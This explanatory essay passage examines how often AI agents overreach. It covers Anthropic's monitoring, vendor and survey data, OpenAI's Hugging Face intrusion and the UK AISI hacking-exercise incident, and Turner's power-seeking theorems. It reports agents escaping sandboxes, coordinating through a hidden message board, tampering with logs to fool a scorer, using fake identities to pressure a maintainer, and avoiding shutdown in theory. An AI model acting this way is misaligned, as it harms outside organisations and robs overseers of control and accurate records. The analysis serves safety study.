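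Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately suspected this. For the newer Mythos 5.2, the company reported that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If it made the model more careful, the tests would underestimate how often the model overreaches.

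Tests can miss problems altogether. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the very long sessions in which such behavior tends to occur are hard to imitate in automated tests.

Anthropic's training figures are somewhat easier to compare with test results, because each training episode is a whole attempt at a task. An automated review flagged the model for escalating its access in about 0.2% of episodes. That is at least twenty times the rate per completion in use, although the tasks and detection methods also differed.

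A low rate can still mean a lot of harm. At 0.01%, 100 million completions would contain 10,000 attempts. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than previous models, but that the consequences tended to be more serious. People also give more capable models broader access and watch them less closely.

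Despite these differences, Anthropic's monitoring and ToolPrivBench both suggest that agents are more likely to seek extra access when something blocks their task. Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access a task needed or when an outage or bug blocked it. The models in ToolPrivBench behaved similarly when tools failed. The most useful figure for a company is probably how often its agent seeks other access after an error or refusal. The company could estimate this by checking its logs for what the agent did after each one.

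### A vendor's count of 188 cases

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for securing agents, so it benefits if customers think such damage is common. But if most of the cases are sound, they show that PocketOS was not an isolated incident and that a company can't protect itself by guarding only against attacks.

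The count of 188 cases doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because that depends on how many agents were running and for how long. The same number would be alarming among a thousand agents but much less so among several million. The count also doesn't show whether the problem is growing, since the number of known cases can rise just because more companies use agents or journalists pay more attention.

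The real number of cases could easily be much higher. A founder who loses a database may write about it publicly, but a large company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to. But damage without an attacker isn't always caused by too much access. An agent can ruin a spreadsheet it needed to edit, and narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented that. For estimating how often agents take more access than they need, the causes of the 188 cases matter more than the total.

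### What companies report in surveys

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organizations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Three in four organizations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year.

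The survey is more informative about what companies allow than about what agents do. Managers should know whether they have dropped an approval requirement, so the 70% figure is fairly credible. The three-in-four figure is much harder to interpret because it combines real security problems with warning signs and counts an organization with a single warning the same as one with daily problems.

About a quarter of respondents reported each of three more specific problems: AI connecting to a system without security approval, reaching data it shouldn't have seen, and starting an action that nobody had approved. The share of organizations with at least one of these problems could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on how many had more than one.

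Another survey, by the research firm EMA, found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That is compatible with the October results, but "beyond their intended scope" could mean anything from reading an extra file to deleting a database. Neither survey gives the share of tasks in which an agent overreached, so they can't confirm or contradict ToolPrivBench's results.

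The October survey also asked respondents to choose their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular option. Others may also define this, since they could pick only two controls, but the result suggests that many organizations rely more on instructions built into the AI, containment or human oversight. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

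While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This makes the incident figures less reliable, because some organizations that reported no problems may not have noticed when an agent went too far.

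## OpenAI's 2026 incident and the argument about catastrophic risk

AI companies can also miss what their own agents do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the break-in the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack.

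Some people see the intrusion as early evidence that humans could lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. Others think OpenAI managed access badly, as many companies do. They disagree mainly about whether correct permissions alone would have prevented the intrusion.

### How isolated agents began to cooperate

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. For many tasks, it also cut off their internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages.

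The store could also hold files. In May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store for other agents. Others found such notes, added their own, and came to use the store as a message board.

The agents did this with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software, as OpenAI explains in its technical report. They did not have to exploit a flaw. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, each agent had permission to use the store, and because the agents shared it, each also had authority to influence the others. Unlike ServiceNow, which built a way for its agents to find one another, OpenAI had tried to keep these agents apart.

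The agents exploited flaws, including some that nobody had known about, to reach the internet. In early July, their activity crashed the store. OpenAI's security team removed the access the agents had gained and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages there. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. By July 19, they also had administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

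OpenAI asked two organizations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organizations identified 1,200 agents on the message board and that these agents sent about 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

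### What made the agents persist

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, because an agent that had solved its task had no reason to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. Some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get. Agents in ToolPrivBench and in Anthropic's monitoring reacted similarly to obstacles.

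The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, not to get the answers. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding one another. But the agents expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack had no effect on their results.

The model may have learned some of this behavior in training. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that the training rewarded them for it.

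OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

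### Power as the ability to reach many goals

The agents were trying to get a better test score, but they collected credentials, information and access to other systems. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. Philosophers and AI researchers had long predicted something like this, because access and resources help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expressed this prediction mathematically.

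Their model consists of a finite number of *states*, such as "the parcel is in the warehouse", and actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

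POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in *s* and can't control that reward. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

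Suppose a parcel is stuck in the wholesaler's warehouse and the address agent can only leave it there. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's reward is 1/2 on average. If the agent can also clear the credit hold and ship the parcel, it can choose the better of two outcomes. The larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the agent's power rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With *n* lasting outcomes to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), which gives 3/4 for three outcomes and 9/10 for nine.

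The formula assumes that the agent already knows every option, so an option counts even if no one has noticed it, as with Gibson's affordances. Reading the schema would therefore not increase the address agent's power in this sense, but it would let the agent use power it already had. Giving itself new permissions would normally increase its power, because it could then reach more outcomes.

### What the theorem proves

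Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about where an agent ends up if it maximizes its long-run average reward. For example, an agent might have three possible lasting outcomes: being switched off, staying on to do job A, or staying on to do job B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, each representing a different goal. Being switched off gets the highest reward under two of these goals, so the agent does best by staying on under the other four. With ten outcomes, being switched off would be best under only a tenth of the goals.

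The theorem generalizes this counting argument. It applies to two sets of lasting outcomes when the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and the sets meet certain conditions on overlap. Any reward function's rewards can be rearranged among the states, and at least as many of these rearrangements make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Because being switched off is a single outcome that leads nowhere else, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it in many environments.

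The theorem does not show what trained models will do. It counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. They can reward an agent for accepting shutdown, although Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to specify a goal that avoids harmful power-seeking. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and trained models are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Finally, it does not show that an agent that gains power takes it from people, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when that happens.

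Later work removed some of these limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal, including any whose decisions depend on the expected value of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained models and predicts that they will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function they were trained on.

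OpenAI's agents seem to have partly met that condition, since they often reasoned about how to satisfy the scorer. But they worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist, and some agents that found the message board refused to take part. Training had also rewarded similar behavior, so a learned habit could explain what happened even if the agents had no general tendency to seek power. The incident is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it.

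### A warning about losing control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models are capable enough to make a loss of control possible. The argument about catastrophic risk is that an agent with a difficult goal looks for whatever actions its surroundings allow. Some of these actions give it access to other systems, where it finds more things it can do. A sufficiently capable agent could eventually reach the systems that people use to monitor or stop it. If it expected those systems to interfere with its goal, it would have a reason to disable them, even if it had no hostility towards people.

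Parts of this sequence happened in July. The agents went from a software store to the internet, and from there to another company's systems. After OpenAI erased their message board, they rebuilt it. METR and Redwood also found that the agents made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions in order to deceive the scorer. People investigating an incident rely on logs too.

One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

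Anthropic has also become more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". In April, the company had described this threat as a model using "powerful affordances within an organization".

This is a modest change. Anthropic says the new rating reflects its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which is different from finding that a catastrophe is likely. ai.rud.is's summary of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the four risks Anthropic assessed had become more severe, but neither was above "low".

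The July intrusion was also far from a catastrophe. OpenAI ended it soon after noticing it, and says it did not affect customers' data. The agents got in one another's way and argued over tactics, and nothing suggests that they had any aim beyond the test. But the argument about losing control does not depend on agents having a grand aim. An ordinary aim was enough to lead these agents to break into two companies' systems, and OpenAI stopped them only because it eventually noticed.

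### A failure of access management

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, said the agent was not really running amok. On this view, the agents did what OpenAI had asked, in an environment it had not closed off properly. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, calls the incident more of a "containment story" and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. A specialist quoted by solomonh in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack* said, "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped".

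There is a good deal of evidence for this view. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, traces the entire escalation to one shared piece of infrastructure with broader access than it needed. OpenAI also had a system that monitors the agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

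Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation even better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. TechSpot reports that in six of them, Claude models had compromised the systems of three organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A model that believes its target is simulated has much less reason to hold back. Even so, Anthropic conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned" and that its operational security had failed.

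Some of the flaws in the OpenAI case were unknown, so nobody could have corrected a permission to account for them. This is the weak point of the access-management view. A defender of that view can reply that OpenAI should not have connected isolated agents to a complicated shared program. But agents need some connections to be useful, and each one could contain an undiscovered flaw.

### A test with intended internet access

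In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident that better distinguishes the two explanations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it often does to measure what a model can do. No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to.

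In 10 of the 122 runs, however, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. One agent also publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

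AISI tested seven models. Its figures for the two that misbehaved also give the totals for the other five.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The model clearly mattered as well as internet access, since access alone should have produced more similar rates. However, the numbers are small, most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and weaker models may have been unable to do the same.

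AISI's setup of the exercise was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. AISI also never told the agents not to deceive people. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who read the published instructions, concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security) that the models found loopholes without breaking any rules, like a genie granting a wish too literally. Outsiders cannot check whether the same was true at OpenAI because, as Forlini notes, the company has not published the instructions it gave its agents.

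Unclear instructions don't fully explain this behavior either, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. An agent also shouldn't need a specific rule to avoid inventing people to mislead a stranger. AISI says it is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Whether correct permissions would have been enough

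If "correct" permissions are the ones that the people in charge intended, AISI's case shows that correct permissions are not enough. AISI intended the agents to have internet access and the access controls worked, but some agents still tried to harm outsiders.

Supporters of the access-management view can reply that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The agents needed the internet only to download tools, so AISI could have limited them to a few approved sites. It was already using such fine-grained controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to this kind of exercise. These controls would probably have prevented most of what happened.

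This is a good reply for AISI's exercise, but not for every job. An agent that contributes to public software projects must be able to propose code and write to the projects' maintainers, and those two permissions are enough for much of what the worst agent did at AISI. A list of permissions cannot separate an honest proposal from a malicious one. The wholesaler's country field, which may control an export check, poses the same problem.

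The right permissions can also change when a company replaces one model with another, because the new model may be able to do more with the same access. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A permission review at AISI would have compared the settings with an outdated approval.

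Correct permissions would therefore probably have been enough at AISI, and might have been enough at OpenAI if those permissions had included much stricter isolation. They are less likely to be enough for agents that need broad access to do their work, and companies increasingly want such agents. The argument about catastrophic risk is strongest for these agents and weakest for agents with narrow jobs. Neither incident shows how likely a catastrophe is.

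Better behavior can reduce the risk that remains. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model attacked infrastructure during the same test. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction may not be enough for a large group of agents. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 10% chance of starting an attack, at least one almost certainly would. Reducing each agent's chance to 0.1% would still leave a 70% chance that at least one did. If the agents shared a message board, the others could then join in.

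OpenAI is also training its agents to stop when a task turns out to be impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, staff knew that agents were using the store as a message board and let the run continue. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.
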